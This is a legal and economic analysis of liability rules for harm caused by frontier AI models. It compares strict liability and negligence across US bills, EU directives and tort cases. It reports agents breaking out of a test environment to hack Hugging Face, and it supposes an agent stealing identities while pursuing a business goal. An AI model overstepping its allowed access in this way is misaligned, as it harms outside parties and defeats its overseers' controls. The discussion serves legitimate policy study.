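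Article 18 lets member states depart from the defence. They can keep existing laws that make manufacturers pay for undiscoverable defects, as Finland and Luxembourg did for all products under the old directive. They can also introduce new exceptions after notifying the Commission, but only for specific categories of product, and only if the measure serves a public interest and is proportionate. A member state could therefore try to remove the defence for frontier AI models, and the patient would then recover damages if she proved a defect and causation.

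| Proposal or law | Who pays | For what harm | Must the victim prove fault or a defect? | Is an unforeseeable or undiscoverable danger excused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers in the chain of development | Mass death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | No | Apparently not, except for open-weight models |
| Rhode Island 2025 and New York bills | Developers of very large models | Injuries to non-users | No, but the model's conduct must be a tort or crime if a human did it | Unexpected behaviour is not; an unidentified hazard usually is |
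| Rhode Island 2026 bill | Any developer, including those who fine-tune | Injuries to anyone | Same as in 2025 | Same as in 2025, with stronger defences |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and some deployers | Physical, property, financial, reputational or psychological harm | Fault, a defect or a broken warranty | Generally yes in design and warning claims; unclear in strict claims |
| European Parliament's 2020 proposal | Operators of listed high-risk systems | Death, injury, property damage and some economic loss, up to a cap | No | No, except for *force majeure* |
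| AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Whoever was at fault | Harm that national law covers | Fault, with help on evidence and causation | Usually, under national fault rules |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly manufacturers, including software developers | Death, injury, damage to property not used only for work, and loss of data not used for work at all | A defect, which courts can sometimes presume | Yes, if the manufacturer proves that nobody could discover the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence |

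### Objections to the American bills

Industry groups have objected most to the Rhode Island bills. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), writing to the House Judiciary Committee, argued that the original developer can see and control little of how others use its model, and that each party should be responsible for the step it controls. The bill partly meets this objection by exempting the developer from liability if the conduct resulted from the negligence of a user or of a company that modified the model. The objection has more force when everyone downstream was careful and the developer could no longer correct the model because it had published the weights.

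TechNet (2026), which lobbies for technology companies, also warned about the effect on open-source developers. This concern applies more strongly to the 2026 bill than to the 2025 one, because the 2026 bill dropped the computing threshold, and a student who fine-tunes a small model could be liable. Restoring the threshold would protect most open-source developers.

TechNet also argued that AI systems have no intentions and that the bill creates an unworkable fiction by presuming that they do. Weil answers that the bill includes this presumption because many people doubt that AI systems have mental states. A court could decide who pays without settling that question, by inferring intent from the system's conduct as it would from a person's. The developer could offer evidence against the inference.

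The bill requires the victim to connect the injury only to the system's conduct. TechNet complained that tracing an injury to a specific development decision is exceptionally difficult, but a negligence claim would require that, and TechNet recommends a negligence standard. Its complaint that there is no human standard of care for a general-purpose model also seems overstated, because the bill considers only what the model was doing when it caused the injury. Comparing the model's conduct with a human's would be harder for work that no human does, such as coordinating hundreds of hacking agents.

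The AI LEAD Act would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm had already happened, which National Law Review identifies as a possible due process concern. Liability for past conduct also could not influence the precautions a developer had already decided against. Applying the Act only to conduct after its enactment would solve both problems, but people already harmed would then have to rely on existing law.

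### Federal pre-emption

Opponents of state legislation also want Congress to override (pre-empt) it with federal law. They argue that developers cannot follow dozens of different rules. Weil replies that strict liability sets no requirements for how to build a model, so developers would face no conflicting instructions. He is right about compliance, but a developer's financial exposure would still vary. An accident that injures 50 people could create strict liability under a Rhode Island rule but not under the ARCH Act. Weil accepts the case for federal liability rules but opposes blocking state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

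Later proposals would affect liability statutes differently. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a draft released by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would bar states for three years from legislating on how AI systems are built, but would let them regulate use. The ARCH Act could be vulnerable to such a ban because it classifies development itself as abnormally dangerous, although a state could argue that the Act only sets rules for compensation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would override state rules on risk disclosures, third-party audits and incident reports, a list that does not include liability.

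In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a proposal that would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had not published a text, so the proposal's effect on strict liability was unknown. The AI LEAD Act would override only conflicting state laws and let states enact stronger protections, so the ARCH Act might be able to operate alongside it.

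Democrats, who have largely resisted weakening state safeguards, won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing AI legislation that includes company liability. If the AI LEAD Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, suggest that the states may act before Congress.

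## Can negligence law reach AI failures that nobody predicted?

If negligence law compensated people harmed by unpredicted AI failures, legislators would have much less reason to pass strict liability statutes. Weil thinks negligence law will often leave these people without compensation. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks it can compensate most of them if courts adapt it.

### Is there a precaution to name?

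A negligence plaintiff must identify what the defendant should have done differently. In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that plaintiffs cannot do this when harm comes from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". If no test would have revealed the behaviour and no known training method would have removed it, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

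A company could always have prevented the harm by not releasing the model, but Weil expects courts to judge only how carefully a company carried out an activity, not its decision to engage in it.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misstates the law. He finds it more natural to describe releasing a dangerous model as a lack of care in developing models, and he argues that courts can treat the release as negligent under either description. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a House of Lords case about a woman hit by a ball outside a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all". In *Lance v Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is "too harmful to be used by anyone".

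These cases show that a court can find that the decision to go ahead was careless, but both involved dangers that somebody could name and roughly measure. The woman in *Bolton* lost because the chance of a ball hitting anyone outside the ground was so small. A developer is in the drug company's position only if it knows, or should know, that a substantial risk remains after its tests.

It can know this without knowing exactly what its model will do. In the earlier Hand formula example, a developer could reasonably skip a $30,000 approval step because the foreseeable hazards had an expected cost of only $25,000. Suppose that its previous models had sometimes damaged customers' equipment in ways that no test had predicted. This record suggests a 1/100 chance of another such accident, which would cost $1,000,000 and which the approval step would also prevent. The court's total becomes:

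$25,000 + (1/100 × $1,000,000) = $35,000

That is more than $30,000, so skipping the approval step is now careless, even though nobody can say how the next accident will happen. The court can add the extra $10,000 because it knows what kind of harm to expect and has some basis for estimating its probability.

Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them. When the claimant's only complaint is that a company made a product at all, the Third Restatement allows a judge to weigh wider social concerns and perhaps find no duty. Judges also defer to social norms, so they would not let a jury find a driver negligent for taking a longer route because it was prettier. He thinks no such norm protects a company that releases a potentially dangerous AI system. California's standard jury instructions ask only what a reasonably careful person would have done, and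 he doubts jurors would sympathise with a company that released a dangerous model because it could not make it safer. He thinks this defence would invite punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish or deter.

He has also looked at how AI developers defend lawsuits over misaligned behaviour. He found that all of them said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. In *Raine v OpenAI*, the estate of a teenager who killed himself alleges that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and had built in guardrails.

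This evidence supports Ramakrishnan only in part. The estate could name an omitted precaution, and OpenAI had evidently thought of the danger, since the company says it tested for it. The case therefore does not test Weil's premise about behaviour that nobody could predict. The parties are also arguing about tests and guardrails, the narrow inquiry Weil expects.

Even that inquiry can be demanding. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge care by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common, so a developer cannot defend itself just by showing that its competitors run no better tests.

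### Burns, explosions and the level of description

Two British decisions from 1963 show that a claimant who proves carelessness can still win or lose depending on how the court describes the harm.

The House of Lords case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) arose from an accident in Edinburgh. Post Office workmen went for tea and left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, began playing there, and the younger one knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, sending up a flame about 30 feet high, and the boy was severely burned.

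The experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim for that reason. One of the judges, Lord Sorn, thought the explosion "differed in kind" from anything foreseeable. The House of Lords disagreed, because anyone could foresee that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably. Lord Jenkins thought the distinction between burning and explosion "too fine to warrant acceptance".

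Nine months later, the Court of Appeal decided *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). One of the three judges was Lord Pearce, who had also sided with the boy. Somebody had accidentally knocked an asbestos lid into a cauldron of molten sodium cyanide, and a few moments later the liquid exploded and burned a worker standing nearby. According to *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company*, a summary for law students, people did not know at the time that asbestos could react this way. The worker lost because the only foreseeable danger was a splash.

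The two decisions are hard to reconcile. A splash would also have burned the worker, so if the court had described his injury as a burn from the cauldron, he could have won as the boy did. *Doughty v Turner Ltd*, a case digest, records that the Privy Council cast doubt on the decision in 2004. Perhaps the best distinction is that everybody knew paraffin burns, but nobody knew what hot asbestos might do. On this view, a court should describe the harm broadly when a known danger causes it by an unexpected route, but not when the danger was unknown.

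If courts took this view, most people harmed through an unpredicted mechanism could recover damages. It would not help the heart-implant patient, because nobody had known that synthetic speech was a source of danger.

American courts face the same choice when they decide the scope of liability.

### What had people foreseen before the Hugging Face break-in?

People had foreseen that a model might attack computers without human direction before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53, enacted ten months earlier, covers cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The act is concerned with much larger disasters, but the foreseen and actual harm need not match in scale. Lord Reid held in *Hughes* that a defendant can be liable for damage far greater than anyone could foresee.

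According to Ramakrishnan, Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. OpenAI had tried to isolate the test environment, which suggests that it saw some danger in letting the agents reach other systems.

It is much less likely that anyone predicted this particular attack, in which hundreds of agents broke into an outside company to help them complete a test. OpenAI could describe the event in these narrow terms and argue, as Lord Sorn did about the explosion, that it differed in kind from anything foreseeable. But agents with hacking skills were a known source of danger, so *Hughes* is the closer precedent. The break-in was a familiar kind of harm caused in an unpredicted way, so a lack of foreseeability would probably not defeat a negligence claim.

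The kind of loss would be a bigger problem. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly enters someone's online database without destroying any data, and the owner has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law currently offers no compensation for that expense. To award it, a court would have to create a new duty of care, perhaps by borrowing from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal statute against hacking. He argues more generally that developers should owe a duty to prevent economic or emotional harm when their models behave much like a person committing a serious wrong. Until courts accept such a duty, Hugging Face might be unable to recover the cost of its investigation even if it proved that OpenAI had been careless and should have expected the attack.

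### Proving that the carelessness caused the harm

A claimant must also show that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. Suppose a model gives a user dangerous medical advice, and she proves that the developer carelessly skipped a safety test. She must also prove that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard, and that this would have protected her. Weil objects that the model's inner workings are too opaque for anyone to trace the connection between a missing test and a bad answer. Under strict liability, the user would only need to prove that the model's advice injured her.

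Henderson, who opposes strict liability for all AI, acknowledges that it seems hard to prove that a "black box" of billions or trillions of inscrutable numbers is defective. Ramakrishnan replies that courts rarely need to examine a model's internals. When they judge a car maker, they consider its policies, its decision to release the car and the car's accident record. They also routinely judge whether people were careless without knowing how the human brain works.

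That answers the worry about proving carelessness better than the worry about causation. On causation, Ramakrishnan relies on the many ways in which courts have eased the claimant's burden:

- When a company fails to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.
- In *Haft v Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the Supreme Court of California made the defendant disprove causation, partly because it was so much more to blame than the victims.
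- In *Gardner v National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. A federal appeals court made the shipowner pay full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

*Zuchowicz v United States* (1998) goes further. A woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital's pharmacy told her to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Her family had to show that the excess dose, and not just the drug, had caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a type of accident more likely, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The user who received dangerous medical advice could rely on this rule if the developer's failure to run the test was negligent because it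 made such advice more likely.

The rule does not answer Weil's argument about emergent behaviour, because the claimant must prove carelessness before she can use it. It also applies only when the accident is of the type that made the conduct careless, so it does not cover a hazard nobody had identified.

Ramakrishnan adds that strict liability could make causation harder to prove in some cases. Suppose a child with an existing mental illness kills himself after talking to a chatbot, and it is unclear whether the chatbot caused his death. Judges tend to be lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. If carelessness no longer mattered, they might dismiss more of these claims, although he admits that this is speculative.

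### The behavioural malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule to make carelessness easier to prove. It is modelled on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the accident alone. For example, a patient who finds that surgeons have left a sponge inside her does not have to prove which of them made the mistake.

Under his rule, a plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way can get the case to a jury. The jury may then find the developer careless without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness, but it does not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. Many states already have a malfunction rule in product liability, but that law covers only products that a company has sold or distributed. A negligence rule would also cover models that a developer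 runs internally.

He suggests two tests courts could use to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model acted much as a person might and did something that would be a serious wrong, such as a crime, if a person did it. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify. A court could also ask whether the model violated a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people. This second test would suit the case of the clinic whose vaccines spoiled. The model's mistake was probably not a crime, but people expect software that saves electricity to leave medical equipment running.

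Ramakrishnan thinks the rule would also help people who cannot find an expert to testify for them. Many independent specialists used to work at the leading AI companies and may still own shares in them, and the organisations that test models depend on those companies for access. One objection is that claimants would uncover less evidence of wrongdoing if they no longer needed it to win. Ramakrishnan replies that evidence of serious fault would still increase their damages, and that it would be wrong to deny someone with a good claim an easier route so that the public can learn more.

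The malfunction rule would help the victims in Weil's example of an agent that steals people's identities while trying to run a profitable business, because they could reach a jury without naming the precaution that the developer had omitted. Ramakrishnan infers from such a malfunction that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed a highly significant risk, or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. But Weil's premise is that neither may be true. If the developer ran every reasonable test and had good grounds to think that the remaining risk was small, a jury that follows the law should find in its favour.

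### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, are Reporters for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to develop common-law principles for physical harm caused by AI. Geistfeld warns that malfunction rules in product liability could punish companies for trying to make AI safer.

Geistfeld is concerned about the Third Restatement's definition of a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer evidently intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate in response to specific physical triggers, so an airbag that does this has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger still gets hurt. But developers often give AI safety measures a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful answer then departs from what the developer intended and counts as a malfunction.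 This makes the developer strictly liable however carefully it designed the system, a result Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax".

Suppose a developer adds a filter intended to block dangerous answers, and it blocks 99 out of every 100. The developer would be strictly liable for the one that gets through, because that answer departs from what the developer intended. A competitor with no filter would not be strictly liable on this basis, because it never intended to block such answers. The competitor might still be liable for a bad design, but the claimant would have to prove it.

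Geistfeld would instead ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expected after adequate warnings about the dangers that nobody can eliminate. This test works less well for people who never dealt with the developer. Hugging Face received no warning about OpenAI's agents, and its expectations would hardly match those of OpenAI's customers. A court would also have to decide how much a vague warning should count. If it were enough for a developer to warn that its model might do anything, customers could no longer call any behaviour a malfunction.

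Ramakrishnan's rule mostly avoids the perfection tax. The test is whether a person would have committed a crime by acting as the model did. The developer's safety goals do not affect the answer, so adding a filter would not increase the developer's liability. A careful developer can also defend itself by showing what it did to prevent the harm, but this defence would leave some victims of unpredicted behaviour without compensation.

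### Who would still go uncompensated?

Negligence law can also leave victims uncompensated when people knew of a hazard but not its probability. In the escaped computer worm example, a jury might decide that the developer reasonably relied on a low estimate of the risk. The victims would then lose even though the harm was foreseeable, because the jury thought the risk was worth taking.

Victims of an unidentified hazard would have the weakest negligence claims. The heart-implant patient could hardly prove a malfunction, because the speech software did what its developer intended and nobody had specific expectations about its effect on implants. Even if she reached a jury, the developer could show that no reasonable search would have revealed the danger.

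Her best option might be to describe the risk as broadly as possible. She could argue that the developer was careless to release a system it did not fully understand, because it risked causing some unexpected harm, and that her injury was such a harm. But if courts accepted this description, almost any harm would count as foreseeable. They would have a good reason to reject it, because a jury cannot weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm without some idea of what it might be. The developer whose earlier models had damaged equipment could use that record to estimate the risk of more damage to equipment, but not the risk to heart implants.

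## Does strict liability make developers search for unidentified hazards?

The heart-implant patient would have her best chance of compensation under a statute like the ARCH Act, which appears to make a developer pay even for a danger nobody knew about. But economists defend strict liability mainly as a way to prevent harm, because people who must pay for accidents have a reason to avoid them. To prevent harm from an unidentified hazard, a developer would have to find it or take precautions that work without finding it.

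### Care levels and activity levels

Much of the economic argument comes from Steven Shavell, a Harvard professor of law and economics. His *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares the two rules by the total benefits people get from their activities minus the costs of accidents and precautions. Shavell assumed that people are risk neutral (they care only about average gains and losses), that the legal system costs nothing to run, and that courts can easily tell whether someone took due care. He ignored causation and other limits on the scope of liability.

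In Shavell's simplest case, only the injurer's behaviour affects the risk. Negligence and strict liability then both lead the injurer to take the right amount of care on each occasion, but only strict liability leads him to engage in the activity the right amount. In a later example, driving carefully costs a driver $50 per trip and imposes an expected $70 of harm on other people, so a trip benefits society only if it is worth more than $120 to the driver. Under negligence law, a careful driver never pays the $70, so he also makes trips that are worth only $60 to him. Under strict liability, he pays for the harm and drives only when the trip is worth more than $120 to him.

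For a business, the same effect works through prices. A strictly liable taxi company adds the expected cost of hitting pedestrians to its fares, so people take fewer taxis. An AI developer could similarly charge more for an agent that might damage other people's computers, and customers would then use it less. But the developer can only add costs it has estimated, so a hazard it has never thought of does not affect its prices.

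Strict liability has a corresponding weakness when victims can also reduce the risk. If drivers pay for every accident, pedestrians who take due care have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done gives both sides the right incentives. He later argued that injurers' behaviour usually matters more, partly because people have strong reasons to avoid serious injury even if they would be compensated. This seems right for the heart-implant patient, who could hardly protect herself from a danger she had never heard of. A clinic could more easily protect its vaccines by fitting an alarm to the refrigerators.

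### Precautions that courts cannot check

The more relevant argument for AI concerns precautions that a court would overlook. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, points out that a court may be unable to observe a precaution, may know too little about its costs and benefits, or may not know that it exists. One of his examples is a new test that a blasting company could have used to predict dangers. Under negligence law, a company that expects the court never to hear of the test has no legal incentive to run it. A strictly liable company will run the test if it costs less than the company expects to save in damages.

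Shavell argues that a court applying strict liability only needs to know how much harm occurred, although he again sets aside causation. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of the economist Mario Rizzo's work, reports his similar argument that courts lack the information to weigh costs and benefits as technology changes. Under strict liability, they would not have to decide what was foreseeable.

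Under strict liability, a court does not have to judge whether a harm was foreseeable. This is a strong argument for strict liability when a developer knows more than a court could learn. For example, the developer's engineers might suspect that their agent behaves differently when it runs for several days, and they might know how to test for this, but no outside expert would think to ask about the test. The argument works only if somebody at the company already has the suspicion, because strict liability does not itself help the developer foresee the harm.

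A strictly liable company also stops adding precautions when the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. In one of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 safety barrier prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so a blasting company builds it. A second $1,000 barrier would prevent only another $500 of expected harm, so the company doesn't build it and pays for the accidents that result. A developer would make the same calculation when deciding which tests to run.

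### The value of learning about a risk

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) examines whether liability rules lead people to find out how dangerous their activities are. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (2014) summarises his result and sets out a similar model.

In their model, an activity is either safe or dangerous. An accident causes harm d<sub>S</sub> if it is safe and a larger harm d<sub>D</sub> if it is dangerous. The injurer does not know which is true but knows the probabilities, π<sub>S</sub> and π<sub>D</sub>. If he spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x), and the total expected cost of activity type i is

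a<sub>i</sub>(x) = x + p(x) × d<sub>i</sub>.

Without further information, he chooses the spending x̄ that would be best for the average harm. If he learns the truth, he can choose x<sub>S</sub> or x<sub>D</sub>, the best spending for the type he actually has. Before the cost of learning, society therefore expects to save

π<sub>S</sub>[a<sub>S</sub>(x̄) − a<sub>S</sub>(x<sub>S</sub>)] + π<sub>D</sub>[a<sub>D</sub>(x̄) − a<sub>D</sub>(x<sub>D</sub>)].

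Learning how dangerous an activity is lowers the expected total cost of care and harm, because the injurer no longer spends too much on care when the activity is safe or too little when it is dangerous. Under strict liability, a risk-neutral injurer without insurance bears that whole total, so he saves exactly what society saves. Shavell concludes that such an injurer looks for information whenever it is worth its cost.

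Shavell found that under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers the decision to become informed or only the care that followed. In another 1992 article, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make people seek too much information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability.

The assumption about probabilities matters most here. Shavell's injurer does not know whether his activity is dangerous, but he knows the probability that it is and can already describe the possible hazard. The model does not cover how he would come to suspect a hazard that nobody had thought of.

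### An illustrative search

In this example with invented figures, a developer can pay $20 million to search a model for a particular kind of flaw before releasing it. There is a 10% chance that the model has the flaw, which would cause $500 million of harm. If the flaw is there, the search has an 80% chance of finding it, and fixing it costs $5 million. The developer is risk neutral, can pay all damages and has no insurance.

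If the developer is strictly liable and does not search, it expects to pay

10% × $500 million = $50 million.

If it does search, it has an 8% chance of finding the flaw and paying for the fix, and a 2% chance of missing the flaw and paying for the harm. Apart from the search itself, it expects to pay

(8% × $5 million) + (2% × $500 million) = $10.4 million.

The search therefore saves it $39.6 million and costs $20 million, so it searches.

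Now suppose the developer is liable only if it fails to fix flaws it knows about. Searching costs it $20 million and obliges it to fix anything it finds, while not searching costs it nothing, so it prefers not to search.

A court can change this by treating the failure to search as negligent. The developer then expects to pay $50 million in damages if it does not search, and nothing if it searches and misses the flaw, because it has taken reasonable care.

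| Rule | Expected cost without a search | Expected cost with a search | Does the developer search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $50 million | $30.4 million | Yes |
| Negligence, with no liability for unknown flaws | $0 | $20.4 million | No |
| Negligence, where failing to search is careless | $50 million | $20.4 million | Yes |

The last rule gives the developer a stronger incentive to search than strict liability does, because a developer that searches also escapes liability for the flaws it misses. Those flaws account for $10 million in expected damages, which the victims bear instead. A $45 million search would cost more than the $39.6 million it saves society, and a strictly liable developer would not carry it out. But if a court mistakenly required the search, a developer under negligence law would pay for it to avoid $50 million in expected damages.

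Strict liability improves most on negligence law when a court would not know to require developers to search for unidentified hazards. When the court would know, both rules can lead developers to search, and the main difference is that strict liability compensates the victims of flaws that the search misses.

A developer that assigns the flaw zero probability expects to pay nothing under any of these rules, so none of them gives it a reason to spend $20 million on the search. It may still be strictly liable for $500 million later, but liability that it did not expect cannot have influenced its decision. A regulation that ordered the search and penalised developers for skipping it could give this developer a reason to search, because it could be sure of the penalty without believing that the flaw might exist. The regulator would still have to know what kind of search to order.

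### When nobody knows the probability

In many cases, a developer thinks a flaw is possible but cannot say how likely it is, which economists call ambiguity. Joshua Teitelbaum, in *A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (2007), studied injurers who do not fully trust their own estimates. Optimists give extra weight to the best outcome and pessimists to the worst. He found that ambiguity generally makes optimists take less care and pessimists take more, so neither negligence nor strict liability is generally efficient. He concluded that negligence may be the better rule because ambiguity affects it less.

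The search example shows why this might be so. Suppose the true chance of a flaw is 10%, but an optimistic developer puts it at 4.5%. Under strict liability, the developer expects the search to save it only about $17.8 million, so it does not search. If a court would treat the failure to search as negligent, the developer expects to save about $22.3 million, so it does search. The expected saving is larger because searching could let the developer escape liability altogether, which offsets some of its optimism.

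Negligence law's advantage is small in this example. A developer that put the chance at 4% would not search under either rule. More importantly, the advantage exists only if the court knows which search to demand, and courts usually do not know this when the hazard is unidentified.

Optimism may be a serious problem in AI development. The people who decide whether to release a model have often chosen their careers because they expect AI to be beneficial, and competitors pressure them to release it quickly. Strict liability relies on their estimate of the risk. If they underestimate it, they will have to pay more in damages later, but possibly only after people have died.

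### Precautions against dangers that nobody can name

A developer may believe that some hazard exists without being able to name it. It may know that its previous models surprised it and that new models can do things the old ones could not. Some precautions reduce harm from many possible causes: keeping agents in an isolated environment, recording and reviewing what they do, or releasing a model to a few customers first.

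Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model has some flaw it cannot describe, which would cause $500 million of harm. A slower release would cost it $15 million in lost sales. It would also reduce the harm from such a flaw by 60%, because the first customers would run into the problem while few people were using the model. The slower release therefore prevents

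10% × 60% × $500 million = $30 million

of expected harm. A developer that must pay for every kind of harm would choose the slower release without ever identifying the flaw.

A negligence court might reach the same result if the developer had a record of similar accidents. But if the developer's estimate is only its engineers' private judgement, a claimant would struggle to prove that reasonable people would have shared it. Under a strict rule, the engineers do not have to convince anyone outside the company. This is probably the best economic argument for dropping foreseeability altogether, since the argument does not depend on the developer discovering anything.

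The tannery in *Cambridge Water* could hardly have found the danger by searching, but it could have taken such a precaution by spilling less solvent. If it had expected to pay for any damage its chemicals might do, known or unknown, it would have had some reason to handle them more carefully. But it might not have acted on such a vague concern, since its managers might well have given the unknown danger a probability of zero.

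The incentive also depends on which strict liability rule applies. A developer that keeps control of its model and is deciding whether to slow its release would probably have to consider unidentified hazards under the ARCH Act, but could generally ignore them under the American common law rule. The common law rule may still reduce some unidentified hazards, because general precautions against known hazards often work against unidentified ones too.

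Slower release also gives people time to learn about the model's hazards. But this lowers the developer's expected liability only if the developer can still act on what it learns, which is much harder once it has published the model's weights.

### Judging a developer in hindsight

A court could also judge the developer's decision using everything known at the time of the trial, an approach Omri Ben-Shahar examined in *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (1998). The court would ask whether a developer that had known about the flaw would have been careless to release the model without fixing it.

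In the search example, a hindsight rule gives a developer the same incentive to search as strict liability. A developer that knew of the flaw would have spent $5 million to prevent $500 million of harm, so the court makes the developer pay even if it could not have known. The developer therefore expects a search to save it $39.6 million.

The two rules differ when a developer that knew about the flaw would still have left it unfixed. If a fix cost $600 million, a hindsight court might find that it was reasonable to release the model without it, and the victims would recover nothing. A strictly liable developer would have to pay, so it would have a reason to look for such flaws before release and perhaps cancel the model. A hindsight court would encourage this only if it also considered whether the developer should have released the model at all.

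Judging in hindsight cannot give developers information they lacked when they made their decisions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle quote Kaplow and Shavell's point that measuring harm accurately in court does not influence injurers who did not know how much harm they might cause. Similarly, a court that discovers a hazard after an accident does not influence the earlier decisions of a developer who did not know about it. The judgment might make other developers more suspicious, but by then the hazard would have been identified.

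### How insurance changes the incentive

Bajtelsmit and Thistle argue that Shavell's results may not hold once injurers dislike risk and can buy insurance. In their model, an injurer may prefer not to have information even when it is free. An uninformed company pays a premium based on the average danger. The premium falls if the company learns that its activity is safe and rises if it learns that the activity is dangerous. Learning therefore exposes the company to what they call classification risk, which it can avoid by remaining ignorant and buying insurance.

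This can happen under strict liability as well as negligence. Information still helps the developer choose its precautions, so whether it prefers to learn depends on how much those precautions would save. A developer has good reason to find out about a flaw it can fix for $5 million, but may not if it suspects the flaw would be expensive or impossible to fix.

Insurance can also protect the people who make the decisions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in 25 years in which outside company directors had to pay damages out of their own pockets. They also cite evidence that doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves. But insurers commonly renew liability policies every year and may charge more to customers with bad records, so some of the incentive remains. An insurer could also demand tests before it covered a model, though it would need some idea of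 what to test for.

### Reasons not to look

Searching for hazards produces evidence as well as safety. Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that the law of causation rewards manufacturers for not testing their products. A person who falls ill after exposure to a chemical must prove that the chemical caused the illness, and often only the manufacturer has had a chance to study the chemical. If the manufacturer never studies it, the victim may be unable to prove her case.

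Strict liability does not remove this problem, because victims must still prove causation. In the search example, suppose victims have only a 40% chance of proving that the model caused their injuries. A developer that does not search then expects to pay $20 million in damages instead of $50 million. If it does search, it expects to pay $24.4 million in total, including the search and any fix. It therefore does not search, even though the search would prevent far more harm than it costs. With these figures, victims need about a 51% chance of proving causation before a strictly liable developer will search.

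An unidentified hazard is likely to fall below that line. If synthetic speech disabled heart implants, doctors would probably blame the implants, and nobody would think of suing the developer. The hazard would stay hidden partly because nobody was looking for it, which would benefit the developer.

Ramakrishnan thinks tort liability will discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing new, poorly understood risks. He finds this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover these risks. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse" and that government bodies or neutral outside experts should make sure developers investigate properly.

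His concern is about tort liability in general, but strict liability seems less harmful than negligence in one respect. An internal memo warning of a danger can help prove that a company was careless, and it can support punitive damages if the company then did nothing. Under strict liability the claimant does not need to prove carelessness, so the memo matters mainly for proving causation and supporting punitive damages. A company that will have to pay anyway has less reason to avoid writing the memo and more reason to read it. However, if the memo would contain the only evidence of what caused the injury, the company still gains by not writing it.

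Wagner proposed making causation easier to prove against manufacturers that had not carried out minimum tests. For AI, a legislature could require courts to presume causation when a developer kept no records of what its agents had done, so that staying ignorant would weaken the developer's defense. The presumption would work best for known types of test, because a legislature cannot list the tests for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

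Firms will also not want to reveal unfavourable information about their products, as Polinsky and Shavell (2012) note. In their model this does not matter under strict liability, because customers know they will be compensated and do not need to know the risk. That reasoning is less convincing for AI, because nobody can fully compensate a person for death and the victims may be strangers who never chose the product. Other developers would also want to know about a flaw that their own models might share.

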